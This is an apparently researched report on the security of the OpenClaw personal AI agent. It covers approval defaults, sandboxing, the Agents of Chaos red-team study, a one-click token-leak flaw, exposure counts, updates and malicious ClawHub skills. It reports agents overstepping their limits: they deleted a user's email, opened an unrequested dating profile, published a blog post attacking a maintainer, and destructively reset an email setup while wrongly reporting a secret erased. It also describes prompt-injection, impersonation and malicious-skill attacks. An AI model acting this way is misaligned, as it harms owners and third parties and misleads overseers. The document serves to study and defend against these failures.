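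But a sandboxed agent loses access to the programs, files and logins on the user's machine. In Steinberger's voice-message story, the agent succeeded by using an audio converter and an OpenAI key already on the machine, and a fresh sandbox would have had neither. Sandboxing also requires container software, which many beginners have never installed. And it does little to protect accounts held elsewhere, since an agent with full access to a mailbox can empty it from inside a container.

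### Which actions need approval

OpenClaw can also ask the owner before it runs a command. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* lists three permission levels: refuse every shell command, allow only those on a list, or allow all of them. A separate setting controls whether the gateway asks the owner about every command, only those not on the list, or none. By default, OpenClaw allows every command without asking, a configuration it calls YOLO ("you only live once") mode.

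An agent that asks before acting keeps all its abilities and leaves the final decision to a person, but in practice people stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of that coding agent approved 97% of its requests. That figure alone proves little, because most requests are harmless, so Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

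Anthropic sells the product. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so an owner might take more care with a home computer. But having nothing to lose wouldn't explain why the testers became less careful as the session went on, and a personal agent that runs all day could easily send 50 requests.

Many users also avoid the questions. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips them entirely. A strict default can therefore leave people with less protection than a milder one if it annoys them enough that they turn it off.

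Anthropic made the automated check the default for individual and team subscribers from 14 August. OpenClaw had announced a similar option by the end of May. OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* explains that commands on an approved list run immediately. A second model reviews the others and can allow one low-risk command at a time, and anything doubtful goes to the owner. The reviewing model can make mistakes, as Anthropic's did when it was wrong about 11% of the dangerous commands, but using one is far better than having no check.

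OpenClaw nevertheless left the review off by default. It wrote "We are not changing the default today" and said it should protect people without taking away their choice. This is a weak reason, because owners could still turn off a review that was on by default. A better argument for waiting is that OpenClaw was still testing the feature, and false alarms could interrupt jobs people relied on.

### Where to keep passwords

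An agent needs keys for its model and chat apps, and often passwords for other services. If one of these enters the text that the model reads, a prompt injection might get the model to send it to a stranger. OpenClaw has therefore moved towards placeholders, called references, which the gateway replaces with the real key or password when a tool needs it, so the agent can use it without it entering the model's input.

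This restriction has little effect on the agent's use of services the owner has set up properly, but it makes the agent less resourceful because it can no longer use whatever keys it finds.

Encrypting the stored passwords protects them if someone copies the disk or a backup. It helps less against malicious software running under the owner's account, because an agent that works overnight must be able to unlock the passwords without the owner, and the malicious software may be able to do the same. A password manager that asks the owner each time would be safer, but scheduled jobs would stop until the owner responded.

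OpenClaw has published a configuration that combines many strict settings. It makes the gateway reachable only from the owner's computer, blocks shell commands and turns off the file tools. The resulting agent is much safer, but it can't do tasks that require changing files, such as renaming invoices.

### Bug or expected behaviour

The OpenClaw project justifies its defaults with a trust model, a set of assumptions about whom the software should protect from whom. In Steinberger's summary, OpenClaw "is built for one trusted person per agent". The model assumes that the owner and anyone the owner gives access can be trusted completely.

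Within that model, OpenClaw's defences come in a fixed order. The owner should first decide who can talk to the agent, then where it can act. The language model's own judgement comes last, because the project assumes someone will manage to manipulate it. According to the same page, most failures happen because somebody messaged the agent and it did what they asked, not because of an exotic attack.

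Much of the harm an agent can do therefore counts as expected behaviour. If an approved person asks it to delete a folder and it obeys, the software has worked as designed. OpenClaw's maintainers also treat a prompt injection as expected behaviour if it doesn't get past a login, a sandbox or some other documented barrier, and they close reports on that basis. They describe running commands without approval as "intentional UX", a deliberate choice about the user's experience.

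There is a good case for this definition. Prompt injection has no complete fix, so if maintainers counted every successful injection as a new vulnerability, they would have an endless list of reports they couldn't resolve. Flaws they can fix, such as the one-click vulnerability of early 2026, would be harder to spot among them.

This definition of a vulnerability is weak because it depends on defaults chosen by the same project. If an injected instruction deletes files outside the agent's work folder while the sandbox is on, the instruction must have escaped the sandbox, which is a vulnerability. The same loss is expected behaviour if the sandbox is off, because there was nothing to escape. A program with fewer barriers therefore has fewer failures that count as vulnerabilities. The trust model is useful for sorting reports, but it can't show that the defaults are reasonable.

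OpenClaw's maintainers don't trust the agent itself. An advisory in OSV (2026), a public database of vulnerabilities, describes a flaw that let an agent change settings on its own gateway that only the owner should control. The maintainers rated the flaw high in severity and fixed it in April by allowing only a short list of changes, reasoning that the model is "not a trusted principal" even when it works for the owner. That boundary is hard to enforce under the default settings, because the agent can run any command without asking on the computer that holds the gateway's configuration file.

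### Agents of Chaos

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people outside the trust model can talk to an agent. The study used six OpenClaw agents in February 2026. Each had an owner, an email account and its own virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running on a server. The agents shared Discord servers with their owners and other people. Four used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents could use the shell without restriction, in some cases with administrator rights, and could rewrite their own instructions. For two weeks, twenty researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail.

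The agents often obeyed people who weren't their owners. One researcher invented an urgent deadline and got an agent called Ash to hand over a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the researcher. Ash then supplied the full text of nine. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to give out a Social Security number from an email. When the researcher asked for the whole email, Jarvis forwarded it with the number still in it, along with bank and medical details that the team had planted.

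Ash also caused damage while trying to keep a secret. A researcher who wasn't its owner asked it to delete an email containing a made-up password. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so with the researcher's approval it reset its entire local email setup. It reported that the secret was gone, but its owner could still see the message on the provider's website. The owner had to reinstall the email software by hand.

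In the most serious case, a researcher changed their Discord display name to that of Ash's owner and opened a new channel. Ash accepted the name as proof of identity and let the impostor rename it, overwrite its instruction files and reassign administrator access. In another test, Ash helped a user write a shared document. The user later added instructions to it, and Ash followed them and tried to shut down other agents.

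The agents handled some attacks well. On the study's website, Shapira and colleagues count ten vulnerabilities and six cases of safe behaviour. Ash rejected more than 14 prompt injections, including some hidden in images or encoded text. An agent called Doug noticed that a researcher had made the same suspicious request to it and to another agent, Mira, and warned Mira without being told to. So the agents were better at rejecting messages that looked like attacks than at refusing ordinary requests from the wrong person.

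These counts don't give a failure rate, because Shapira and colleagues set out to find single examples of serious failure, as security testers usually do, and stated that they weren't estimating how often such failures happen.

Steinberger objected mainly that the paper presented OpenClaw with its guardrails disabled as the normal product. The original February text disclosed the shell access and administrator rights and listed them among the researchers' own choices, but it did not state that the setup went against OpenClaw's advice. By April, Shapira and colleagues had added that the permissions were "in contrast to the default settings" and that OpenClaw is not meant for several users who don't trust each other. They now describe what they tested as a "homebrewed" system. Steinberger was right about the framing, and the paper's description of the setup now largely matches his.

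His argument about sandboxing was weaker, because sandboxing was already off by default when the study began. The virtual machines also kept the agents away from the researchers' personal computers, though they couldn't protect the email accounts and files the agents needed for their work.

The default for shell commands then moved closer to the study's setup. An OpenClaw advisory indicates that a default installation on a Mac once refused shell commands. By April, OpenClaw's documentation stated that running commands without approval "is now the default host behavior", where the host is the computer outside the sandbox. Steinberger's post, which includes figures up to 30 April, criticised the researchers for granting broad shell access. New users were by then getting that access by default, though not the administrator rights in the study's setup.

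Stricter shell settings would not have prevented the worst failures, because an agent that can read and send email can leak it without running unusual commands. If each agent had responded only to its owner on Discord, far more would have been prevented, though not everything, because anyone can write to an email address. One test overwhelmed an agent's email server with large attachments.

*Agents of Chaos* is therefore poor evidence about a personal agent that only its owner can message, but much better evidence about a shared agent, which many teams will want. OpenClaw's developers seem to have recognised that people were sharing agents against the project's advice. A late-February release added a security check that flags signs of several people using one agent.

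### When agents did what nobody had asked

In three of the best-known incidents from February 2026, the agent went further than a person had asked or expected, with no attacker involved.

Jack Luo, a computer science student, told an OpenClaw agent to explore what it could do and to join platforms for agents. Luo later discovered that the agent had created a profile on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site where agents act for people, and was screening possible partners. Luo had not explicitly asked for this and said the profile was not an authentic description.

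The most useful default would have been to require the agent to ask its owner before opening an account or publishing anything in the owner's name. Limiting who could give commands wouldn't have helped, because the owner gave the instructions, and an ordinary sandbox with internet access wouldn't have helped either. Command approval might have helped, but a command that submits a form to a dating site can look much like one that fetches a web page.

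In the second case, an agent deleted email from the inbox of Summer Yue, who works at Meta. Compaction had apparently removed Yue's instruction to wait before deleting anything, so the underlying mistake was to keep a safety rule only in the conversation. Read-only access to email by default would have prevented the deletions even without the instruction. A gateway rule requiring approval to delete mail would also have prevented them, provided Yue had read the requests. Both make the agent slower at clearing an inbox, which is what Yue wanted it to do.

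Yue's messages to stop also had no effect. The gateway can recognise certain messages as stop commands without leaving the decision to the model. The late February release added the exact phrase "do not do that" to those commands. This kind of emergency stop takes away almost none of the agent's usefulness, but many emails may be gone by the time the owner notices a problem.

Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the widely used charting program matplotlib, turned down a code change that an AI agent had submitted. The agent, which someone else had installed, then published a blog post attacking him by name. Requiring the owner's approval before publication could have prevented this if the owner had read the post and declined. But an owner who wanted a fully independent agent could have switched that requirement off, so default settings protect outsiders only as long as owners keep them.

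An approval rule for public posts and new accounts might work better than one for shell commands. Anthropic found that its users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Users may also reject plans because they want something different, but the gap is some evidence that they read questions about things they understand. A request to publish an article about a named person is easier to judge than a line of code. The rule would inconvenience owners who want an agent to run a social media account while they sleep.

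### What version 2.0 changed

Version 2.0 gave owners better controls in August 2026. According to OpenClaw's official release notes, *v2026.8.1*, each session can now have its own level of access, from read-only to full, and only administrators can grant full access. If a script changes after the owner has reviewed it, the gateway requires new approval or refuses to run it. However, a session with no access level keeps the previous settings, so a long-standing user can install the update and still have an agent with the old permissions.

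*The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the installer now stops if it would make the gateway available over a network without a login. This protects even people who never open the settings. Few owners would want that configuration, so blocking it takes almost nothing away from them.

TechSpot noted that the sandbox remained off by default. This matters more than it did in January because easier installation brings in people who are less likely to know what a sandbox is. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a machine-written summary of a critical review in The Register, similarly says that users have to arrange their own security.

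Version 2.0 protects passwords from the model better than before by masking them when the owner enters them, so they never appear in the chat history or in the text that the model reads. Owners can also connect the password manager 1Password. Without it, the passwords go into a local store that OpenClaw does not encrypt on disk. Pogorelec adds that the browser app keeps an unencrypted copy of part of the conversation to start faster. Full-disk encryption would make the stored passwords and the conversation copy hard to read for a thief who steals the computer while it is switched off, but it would not stop malicious software running under the owner's account from reading them.

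Shared sessions are the largest change to the trust model. An owner can invite someone to read a session, suggest changes, work on a draft or take part directly. According to OpenClaw's documentation, these access levels are neither a security boundary nor a way to isolate users from one another. After an owner withdraws someone's access, the app may briefly still show that access as available, until the page refreshes or the gateway refuses a request.

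Sharing is also riskier because, by default, any agent with tools that runs outside a sandbox can read and search every session on the same gateway, including other users' conversations. A person with full participation in one session may therefore be able to ask the agent about the others. This is convenient for a small team that already shares everything, but a freelancer who invites a client into one project could unintentionally expose another client's files on the same gateway. Separate gateways would solve the problem, but the freelancer would have to maintain two agents that can't draw on each other's work.

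In the first weeks after version 2.0, OpenClaw had widened its stated trust model to match the new feature but had not tightened what the agent could do by default. In May it described each gateway as serving a single user. By 21 September it described the boundary as one operator "or a team whose members trust each other". According to the September documentation, the agent could still run commands without approval by default, and access across sessions was still on.

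### Stricter defaults in NanoClaw and NemoClaw

NanoClaw uses containers by default, so the agent can't touch a folder until the owner shares it. An owner who forgets to adjust a setting will notice that the agent can do too little, whereas the same oversight in OpenClaw leaves the agent able to do too much, which the owner may not notice until something goes wrong. However, NanoClaw can't run without container software, and its small core probably leaves users to add features that OpenClaw already has.

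Nvidia's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside OpenShell, Nvidia's own sandbox program, which controls the files and network addresses the agent can reach. Users keep OpenClaw's features and much of its large collection of skills, although some skills will fail until the owner allows the connections they need. OpenClaw's licence let Nvidia supply safer defaults without waiting for the project to agree on them. But these defaults help only people who know enough to choose NemoClaw, who are probably not the people who most need them.

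Neither design makes the agent's decisions trustworthy. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), which generates attacks on agents automatically, tested seven frameworks in October. It classed NemoClaw and ZeroClaw as security-oriented and OpenClaw as built mainly for functionality, and found its attacks effective even against the most advanced systems. Accidents can also still happen. Yue's agent could have deleted the same emails from inside NanoClaw if it had had the same access to the mailbox.

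Even so, OpenClaw could turn its sandbox on for beginners and let experienced users who write their own configuration keep the current default. The guided setup in version 2.0 already searches the computer for AI subscriptions and tests whether the chosen model responds. It could also look for container software, turn the sandbox on if it finds any, and ask which folders the agent needs. Some beginners would still have to install the container software, and some jobs would fail until the owner shared another folder. But sharing a folder takes a minute, and owners can rarely restore deleted files that quickly.

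## Getting security fixes to copies already installed

Careful defaults limit the damage an attacker can do, but they can't prevent programming errors. OpenClaw's maintainers can correct one within days, but copies already running stay vulnerable until their owners install the new version.

When the operator of a hosted service such as Moltbook fixes a flaw, the fix reaches every user at once. OpenClaw's maintainers can't update installed copies themselves, so each owner has to learn that a fix exists, install it and restart the gateway. Sometimes the owner must also replace passwords and keys, because installing a new version doesn't stop a thief from using ones already stolen.

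Publishing a fix can increase the risk to users who are slow to install it, because anyone can compare the new code with the old and find the flaw it corrects.

### The one-click flaw of January 2026

An OpenClaw owner can manage the gateway from a control page in a web browser. The browser stores an access token, which works like a password. In versions before 2026.1.29, a link could give the control page the address of a different gateway, and the page would send the token there without asking the owner. According to OpenClaw's advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-G8P2-7WF7-98MQ* (2026), whoever received the token could change the gateway's settings, including the sandbox, and run commands on the computer. The fix makes the page ask the owner to confirm a new address.

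GCVE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), a copy of the public record of the flaw, lists a score of 8.8 out of 10. The score is high because the attack is simple, works over the internet, requires no account, and can expose or change everything the gateway controls. The same formula would give 9.8 if the owner did not have to click a link or visit a malicious site for the attack to work.

Gateways that accepted connections only from their own computer were also vulnerable. An outsider can't connect to such a gateway directly, but the owner's browser can because it runs on the same computer, so it "acts as the bridge", according to the advisory. Keeping the gateway off the internet, usually the first thing security advisers recommend, was therefore not enough to protect it.

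The security company Ethiack was the first to report the flaw, which its automated AI tester found in under two hours. *One-click RCE on OpenClaw in under 2 hours* (Branquinho, 2026) includes Ethiack's log of what followed. A second company, depthfirst, found the same flaw separately and acknowledges in *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) that someone else had also reported it.

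| Date (2026, times in UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 January, 18:02 | Ethiack reports the flaw privately to the maintainers |
| 27 January, 17:12 | Ethiack submits a proposed fix at their request |
| 28 January, 21:32 | The fix enters the main copy of the code |
| 29 January | Ethiack describes the flaw publicly |
| 30 January | Version 2026.1.29 comes out with the fix |
| 1 February | depthfirst publishes its own description; the CVE record appears at 22:34 |
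| 2 February | The technology press reports the flaw; the project's advisory enters GitHub's database at 23:41 |

Other accounts give different dates. SecurityScorecard's *Beyond the Hype* puts the release on 29 January, the date in the version number, while The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026) puts it on 30 January. The later date fits better with independent daily scans of the internet by the security company Bitsight, which first found copies using the OpenClaw name on 30 January, according to Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*. SecurityScorecard says copies with the older names predate the fix.

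The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026) credits the discovery to depthfirst and dates the first public disclosure to 3 February, when SecurityWeek covered it. Both claims conflict with the earlier records. The flaw also has a second identifier in circulation, because GitHub's database briefly held two advisories for it. GCVE's *GHSA-R2C6-8JC8-G32W* (2026) shows that the duplicate appeared early on 2 February and GitHub withdrew it that evening.

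On the dates above, Ethiack's description came out about a day before most users could install the fix. According to the Toronto notice, the patch came out shortly before disclosure, which is the order security researchers normally aim for. The maintainers were quick to correct the code, doing so about 52 hours after the private report.

### Four flaws that also affected careful owners

In *Claw Chain* (2026), the data security company Cyera describes four flaws it reported to OpenClaw's maintainers in April. The most serious, with a severity score of 9.6, let an attacker write files outside the OpenShell sandbox. A related flaw, scored 7.7, let an attacker read files outside it. Another, scored 8.8, could reveal keys and passwords through commands that had passed OpenClaw's safety check. The last, scored 7.8, let a program already running on the computer impersonate the owner.

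To exploit these flaws, an attacker first needed a foothold, such as a malicious plugin or a successful prompt injection. Cyera was mainly concerned that an attacker inside the sandbox could combine the flaws to steal keys, gain the owner's privileges and leave changes that would survive a restart. Each step could look like an agent's normal activity, which makes it hard for security software to detect.

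Owners who had chosen a strict sandbox still needed updates. Blocking outside connections to the gateway would not have been enough either, because a malicious web page or plugin can reach the agent anyway.

OpenClaw fixed all four flaws on 23 April, and Cyera published its report on 15 May. Owners therefore had 22 days to update before Cyera described the attack, which was far better than in January. But OpenClaw began a series of faulty releases the day after the fixes came out.

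### How many installations were exposed

Security companies count exposed installations by scanning the internet for OpenClaw's control page or other signs of the program. A scan can show that a gateway is reachable, meaning it answers outside connections. Further tests are needed to show that it is unauthenticated (it lets strangers in without a password or token) or vulnerable (it runs a version with a known flaw). News reports often don't distinguish between these three conditions.

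Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* gave an early count at the end of January. SecurityScorecard published its first figure on 9 February, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Three days later, *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026) reported a much larger one. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) gave another count from Censys data in March, and Cyera took figures from the search engines Shodan and ZoomEye in May. The largest of the disputed totals comes from Clawspiral's *Four Critical OpenClaw Vulnerabilities Patched, 245,000 Servers Were Exposed*.

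| Figure | Who counted, and when in 2026 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 21,639 | Censys, 31 January | reachable control pages under the two older names |
| over 30,000 | Cruz, 27 January to 8 February | distinct reachable installations over 13 days |
| 40,214 | SecurityScorecard, 9 February | reachable installations |
| over 135,000 | SecurityScorecard, in Constantinescu, 12 February | reachable installations |
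| 63,070 | CyberDesserts with Censys data, 31 March | reachable installations in a fresh scan |
| about 65,000 | Cyera with Shodan data, May | reachable servers |
| about 180,000 | Cyera with ZoomEye data, May | reachable servers |
| 245,000 | Clawspiral, after Cyera's report | Cyera's two figures added together |

None of these figures counts unauthenticated gateways. Censys found that most of the installations it could reach still asked for a token.

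According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, SecurityScorecard estimated that an attacker could use a known flaw to take over 12,812 of the 40,214 exposed installations, or about a third. About ten days after version 2026.1.29 came out, 18,328 of the 23,505 control pages that SecurityScorecard could identify by title still used the program's earlier names, Clawdbot or Moltbot, so they were probably older than the fix. This suggests that most owners of reachable copies had not updated them, although people who put a gateway on the open internet may be less careful than other owners.

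The jump to 135,000 came from the same SecurityScorecard team, whose online dashboard updates every 15 minutes. The number of exposed computers is unlikely to have more than tripled in three days. The first count had 40,214 installations at only 28,663 internet addresses, and the 135,000 probably also includes several installations at some addresses. SecurityScorecard's page lists 42,900 addresses but links 53,300 installations to earlier breaches, so if those figures date from the same time, the company must have counted some addresses more than once.

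The 245,000 figure is a mistake because it adds the results from Shodan and ZoomEye, which search the same internet, and so counts many servers twice. Cyera reported the two results separately. ThaiCERT's *Claw Chain Vulnerabilities in OpenClaw Could Lead to Data Theft* gives a range of 65,000 to 180,000, which is a more sensible way to present two estimates of the same total. Clawspiral also describes all 245,000 servers as exposed to the attack, but Cyera didn't measure how many lacked the April fixes.

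The published counts don't show whether exposure rose or fell. CyberDesserts concluded that it fell by about 53% between February and the end of March, and took this as a sign that owners had responded to the warnings, but it was comparing SecurityScorecard's count of 135,000 with Censys's count of 63,070. Censys's own counts almost tripled from January to March, but they aren't reliably comparable either, because the January search was narrower.

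There is good reason to think it rose in February, though. Jeremy Turner of SecurityScorecard explained in *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* that the first scan after a fix usually finds the most exposed copies and later scans find fewer. With OpenClaw the number grew, because new people were installing it faster than others were securing it. Some of them were installing old versions. Cruz found that the number of copies under the Moltbot name kept increasing after the project was renamed OpenClaw, and could not explain why.

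### Evidence of attacks

None of these counts shows that anyone broke in. On 3 February the US cybersecurity agency CISA noted in the CVE record that a demonstration of the one-click flaw existed, but it listed no attacks. The next day, the University of Toronto found no confirmed widespread exploitation.

Cheek (2026), a researcher at the security company Flare, made a much stronger claim on 19 February in *Widespread OpenClaw Exploitation by Multiple Threat Groups*. Cheek wrote that criminals had begun exploiting OpenClaw within 72 hours of its becoming popular, and listed the one-click flaw among their methods. But most of the cases in the post involve malicious skills, and Cheek names no victim of the one-click attack. Cheek also attaches the flaw's CVE number to a campaign that worked by persuading users to install malicious software themselves. The post mentions 312,000 installations,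 but that figure counts computers with OpenClaw's default port open, and other programs can use the same port.

Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) shows that VulnCheck added this flaw to its list of flaws used by attackers on the same day as Flare's post. The entry gives no evidence and may be based on that post, so it shouldn't count as separate confirmation. Exploit Intel also lists 11 public code repositories related to the flaw and rates four as working demonstrations, so an attacker would not have needed much skill.

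There is better evidence that attackers were looking for gateways. Cruz quotes the operators of a honeypot (a decoy set up to attract attackers), who saw the first probes within minutes. Some visitors skipped the language model and tried to get past the gateway's login. CyberDesserts reports that at the end of March the monitoring company GreyNoise saw 9,993 IP addresses probing OpenClaw's default port and classed 3,282 of them as malicious. Some of the probes were probably aimed at other software.

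SecurityScorecard explains that it linked an installation to an earlier breach if the organisation hosting it had appeared in past breach records. Those breaches may have had nothing to do with OpenClaw, so the link is weaker evidence of attacks than it sounds. Infosecurity Magazine took an early figure of 549 linked installations as a sign that attacks were already happening.

The public record shows many attempts to exploit CVE-2026-25253 but very little proof that anyone lost data through it. This is only slightly reassuring, because a thief who used a valid token to take data from a home computer would leave few signs that an outside researcher could see. The risk also continued long after the fix. On 11 October, an automated forecast in GCVE's record put the chance of attacks using the flaw within 30 days at about 24%.

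### Automatic updates and the "rough week"

OpenClaw can install fixes without waiting for the owner, but this feature is off by default. OpenClaw's *Automatic updates* describes how it worked in September 2026. On the stable channel, which OpenClaw recommends for most users, the gateway waits after each release for a period that varies between copies. It lets the agent finish its current work, then gives a one-minute warning. If the agent is still busy after 15 minutes, the update goes ahead. An administrator can postpone the update once, by an hour.

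OpenClaw's April documentation gave an example with a six-hour delay and a further 12-hour spread. With those settings, a copy that was switched on would have had the January fix within about 18 hours. Nearly all such copies would have been safe by 31 January, the day before depthfirst's post and the CVE record appeared. These settings would have helped more inattentive owners than any other proposal.

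But automatic updates would have spread the faulty releases of late April just as fast. OpenClaw apologised for these on 5 May in a post about its "rough week". Starting around version 2026.4.24, gateways became slower, some installations got stuck trying to repair their plugins, and connections to Discord, Telegram and WhatsApp became less reliable.

The cause was partly an attempt to improve security. Recent attacks on npm packages had made the maintainers worry about indirect dependencies, which are packages that other packages install, sometimes with scripts that run during installation. The maintainers began moving optional features out of OpenClaw's core so that each user would need fewer packages. This work stayed half finished for several releases, during which the gateway checked and repaired plugins whenever it started or updated. The project admitted that it had underestimated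 how hard the work would be, and that too much of the release and review work still depended on its founder.

Some people went back to older versions, and anyone who chose one from before 23 April would have lost the fixes for the four flaws Cyera found. A faulty update can therefore waste people's time, lead them to undo earlier security fixes, and give them a good reason to put off the next update.

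Spreading an update over 12 hours would not have prevented this. The project says the problem had become obvious by version 2026.4.29, which was five days after it started, judging by the dates in the version numbers. By then every copy with automatic updates would have had a faulty version. A staggered release protects later users only if somebody notices the fault and stops the rollout before it reaches them.

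An attacker who took over a maintainer's account could publish a malicious version that automatic updates would then install. Account takeovers compromised several npm packages in late 2025, and the University of Toronto advised people to turn off automatic npm downloads and review each package first. This is sensible for an organisation with staff to review packages, but a freelancer who only turns off automatic downloads will probably keep running an old version. OpenClaw's post doesn't describe any such attack on its own package, whereas unpatched copies were certainly common, so updating too slowly looks like the greater danger for home users.

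OpenClaw has since made failed updates less disruptive. According to the *Release notes* for version 2026.9.1, updates now stop before a known problem can prevent the gateway from restarting, and the instructions for recovery are clearer. That release also contained 1,186 proposed changes from 281 contributors, so it added a lot of new code that could fail.

### Fixes without new features

Much of the risk in updating comes from the new features that arrive with a fix. Many software projects reduce it with long-term support (LTS) versions, which receive fixes for an extended period but otherwise stay the same. OpenClaw promised to announce an LTS version after the April releases.

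OpenClaw's *On the Road to LTS* describes monthly "extended-stable" releases, which add security and reliability fixes from later versions to an existing one. The first, 2026.6.33, was based on version 2026.6.11. OpenClaw supports each release until the next one comes out, for at least a month, and calls the arrangement a step towards full long-term support. A month is short for a company that tests software before using it, but these releases would have let a cautious owner avoid changes as disruptive as those in April.

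OpenClaw's *Release channels* states that the channel for these monthly versions never installs updates automatically, although they seem well suited to it because each patch should change little. Owners must therefore choose between automatic updates that include new features and small patches that they have to install themselves. OpenClaw could offer a third option, where the gateway installs security patches for the current monthly version automatically and asks before moving to the next month's. A patch could still break something, but much less code would change without the owner's agreement.

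### Warnings and refusal to start

Warnings inside the program are less intrusive. By September, OpenClaw's gateway logged a notice at startup when a newer version existed, and the control page could show an update card. Someone who talks to the agent only through Telegram can easily miss these notices. Owners can also turn off the version checks that trigger them, which disables automatic updates too.

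Frequent releases make such notices less useful. Releasebot's *OpenClaw Release Notes* (2026) lists version 2026.11.3 on 10 November, and the version number suggests this was already the third release that month. If notices appear every few days, owners may learn to ignore them, as Claude Code's users did with approval requests. A message in the owner's usual chat app, sent only when a release fixes a serious flaw, would be much harder to miss. The gateway, not the model, would have to send it so that a prompt injection couldn't suppress it.

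A program can also refuse to start in a dangerous state. Cruz notes that the first release under the OpenClaw name removed the option to run the gateway with no authentication. This helped people who installed that version, but not those who were still running or newly installing Clawdbot and Moltbot. Cruz also found that the gateway accepted a token as weak as the single letter "a". Requiring a minimum length, or having the program generate the token, would fix that with almost no inconvenience.

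Some owners also accidentally bypassed the login by putting another program in front of the gateway to make it available online. The gateway then treated every visitor as a local user. A check at startup can't easily detect this, because all connections reach the gateway from its own computer. A stronger password rule would not have stopped CVE-2026-25253 either, because the control page gave away a valid token regardless of the token's length.

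## Checking add-ons and packages supplied by others

A user who installs every OpenClaw update can still add a malicious skill. ClawHub, the public registry, lets almost anyone publish a skill, and the agent follows an installed skill with all the permissions the agent already has. The project therefore has to decide how much to check skills before users can install them.

### How a skill reaches a user's computer

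The author writes the skill in a folder and uploads it to ClawHub. According to OpenClaw's May documentation, uploading requires only a GitHub account at least one week old. An unofficial guide, *ClawHub*, gives the minimum age as 14 days. The registry then creates a public listing, which OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works* describes as a record of the skill's owner, versions, files, download count and scan results. A user, or an agent acting for the user, can install the skill with one command, which copies its files into a local folder.

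When a task seems to match the skill's description, the agent loads the full instructions into the text that the model reads. The instructions can then do as much damage as code. For example, a skill for renaming invoices could include a sentence telling the agent to send a copy of each one to the skill's author. The skill would contain no program for antivirus software to recognise. The agent would send the files with its ordinary tools, and by default it wouldn't ask the owner before running a command. The model also has more reason to follow these instructions than a prompt injection in a supplier's invoice, because the owner chose to install them.

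Reading the skill files would have exposed many of the malicious skills that researchers found in early 2026, because the people who wrote them made little effort to hide what they wanted. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, told The Stack that users can no longer check a program by reading it first. He argued that a skill file may look innocent, and that what matters is how the model interprets it. This is true of skills with subtle instructions.

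### Cisco's test of a single skill

In January 2026 Chang, Narajala and Habler, three researchers at Cisco, ran a third-party skill called "What Would Elon Do?" in OpenClaw and checked the skill with a scanner Cisco had built. The scanner found nine problems, two of them critical and five of high severity. One critical problem was an instruction to silently send data to a server that the skill's author controlled. The other was an instruction for the agent to ignore its safety guidelines and send the data without asking. Chang and colleagues concluded that OpenClaw "fails decisively".

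Chang and colleagues called the skill "functionally malware", but it was probably a demonstration by the security researcher O'Reilly, who had published a skill of the same name. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* reports that O'Reilly's skill only showed users a message saying they had been harmlessly hacked. He also used a flaw in the registry to add about 4,000 false downloads. The skill rose to the top of the charts, and developers in seven countries installed it before he ended the experiment. Chang and colleagues also noted that somebody had inflated the ranking of the skill they described to first place.

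Cisco's test of one skill shows that OpenClaw put no barrier between an installed instruction and a command on the computer, but it can't show how common bad skills are. O'Reilly's experiment shows that a high download count was no evidence of safety. Chang and colleagues also cite earlier research by other people, separate from Cisco's test, which found that 26% of 31,000 skills contained a vulnerability.

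### The ClawHavoc campaign

A few days later, Oren Yomtov, a researcher at the security company Koi, worked with an OpenClaw agent to audit all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, and he confirmed every finding. They found 341 malicious skills, 335 of which appeared to come from one campaign that Koi named ClawHavoc.

The ClawHavoc skills had professional-looking documentation that told users to install an extra program first. On Windows, this program recorded keystrokes. On a Mac, it was Atomic Stealer, which takes saved passwords, browser data and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. Criminals can rent Atomic Stealer for $500 to $1,000 a month. Koi counted 111 skills that posed as cryptocurrency tools and 57 that posed as YouTube tools. Another 29 had names similar to "ClawHub", to catch people who mistyped it, and 28 pretended to keep the user's software up to date.

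Of the other six skills, two hid a back door in code that otherwise worked, and three prompted users to install a fake login tool. The last posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's settings file, which can contain keys, to an outside address.

About 12% of the registry was malicious, but one campaign supplied 98% of the bad skills, so we can't infer much about the average author from that figure. VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* attributes a larger set of packages to 12 accounts, one of which uploaded 677. With so few people involved, the percentage mostly reflects how fast they could upload copies. Koi did not count victims, so nobody knows how many people followed the instructions.

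### What the later scans counted

On 16 February Koi raised its count of malicious skills on ClawHub to 824, more than double its previous count. ClawHub had by then passed 10,700 skills, and the malicious share had fallen to at most 8% because the number of skills from honest authors had grown even faster.

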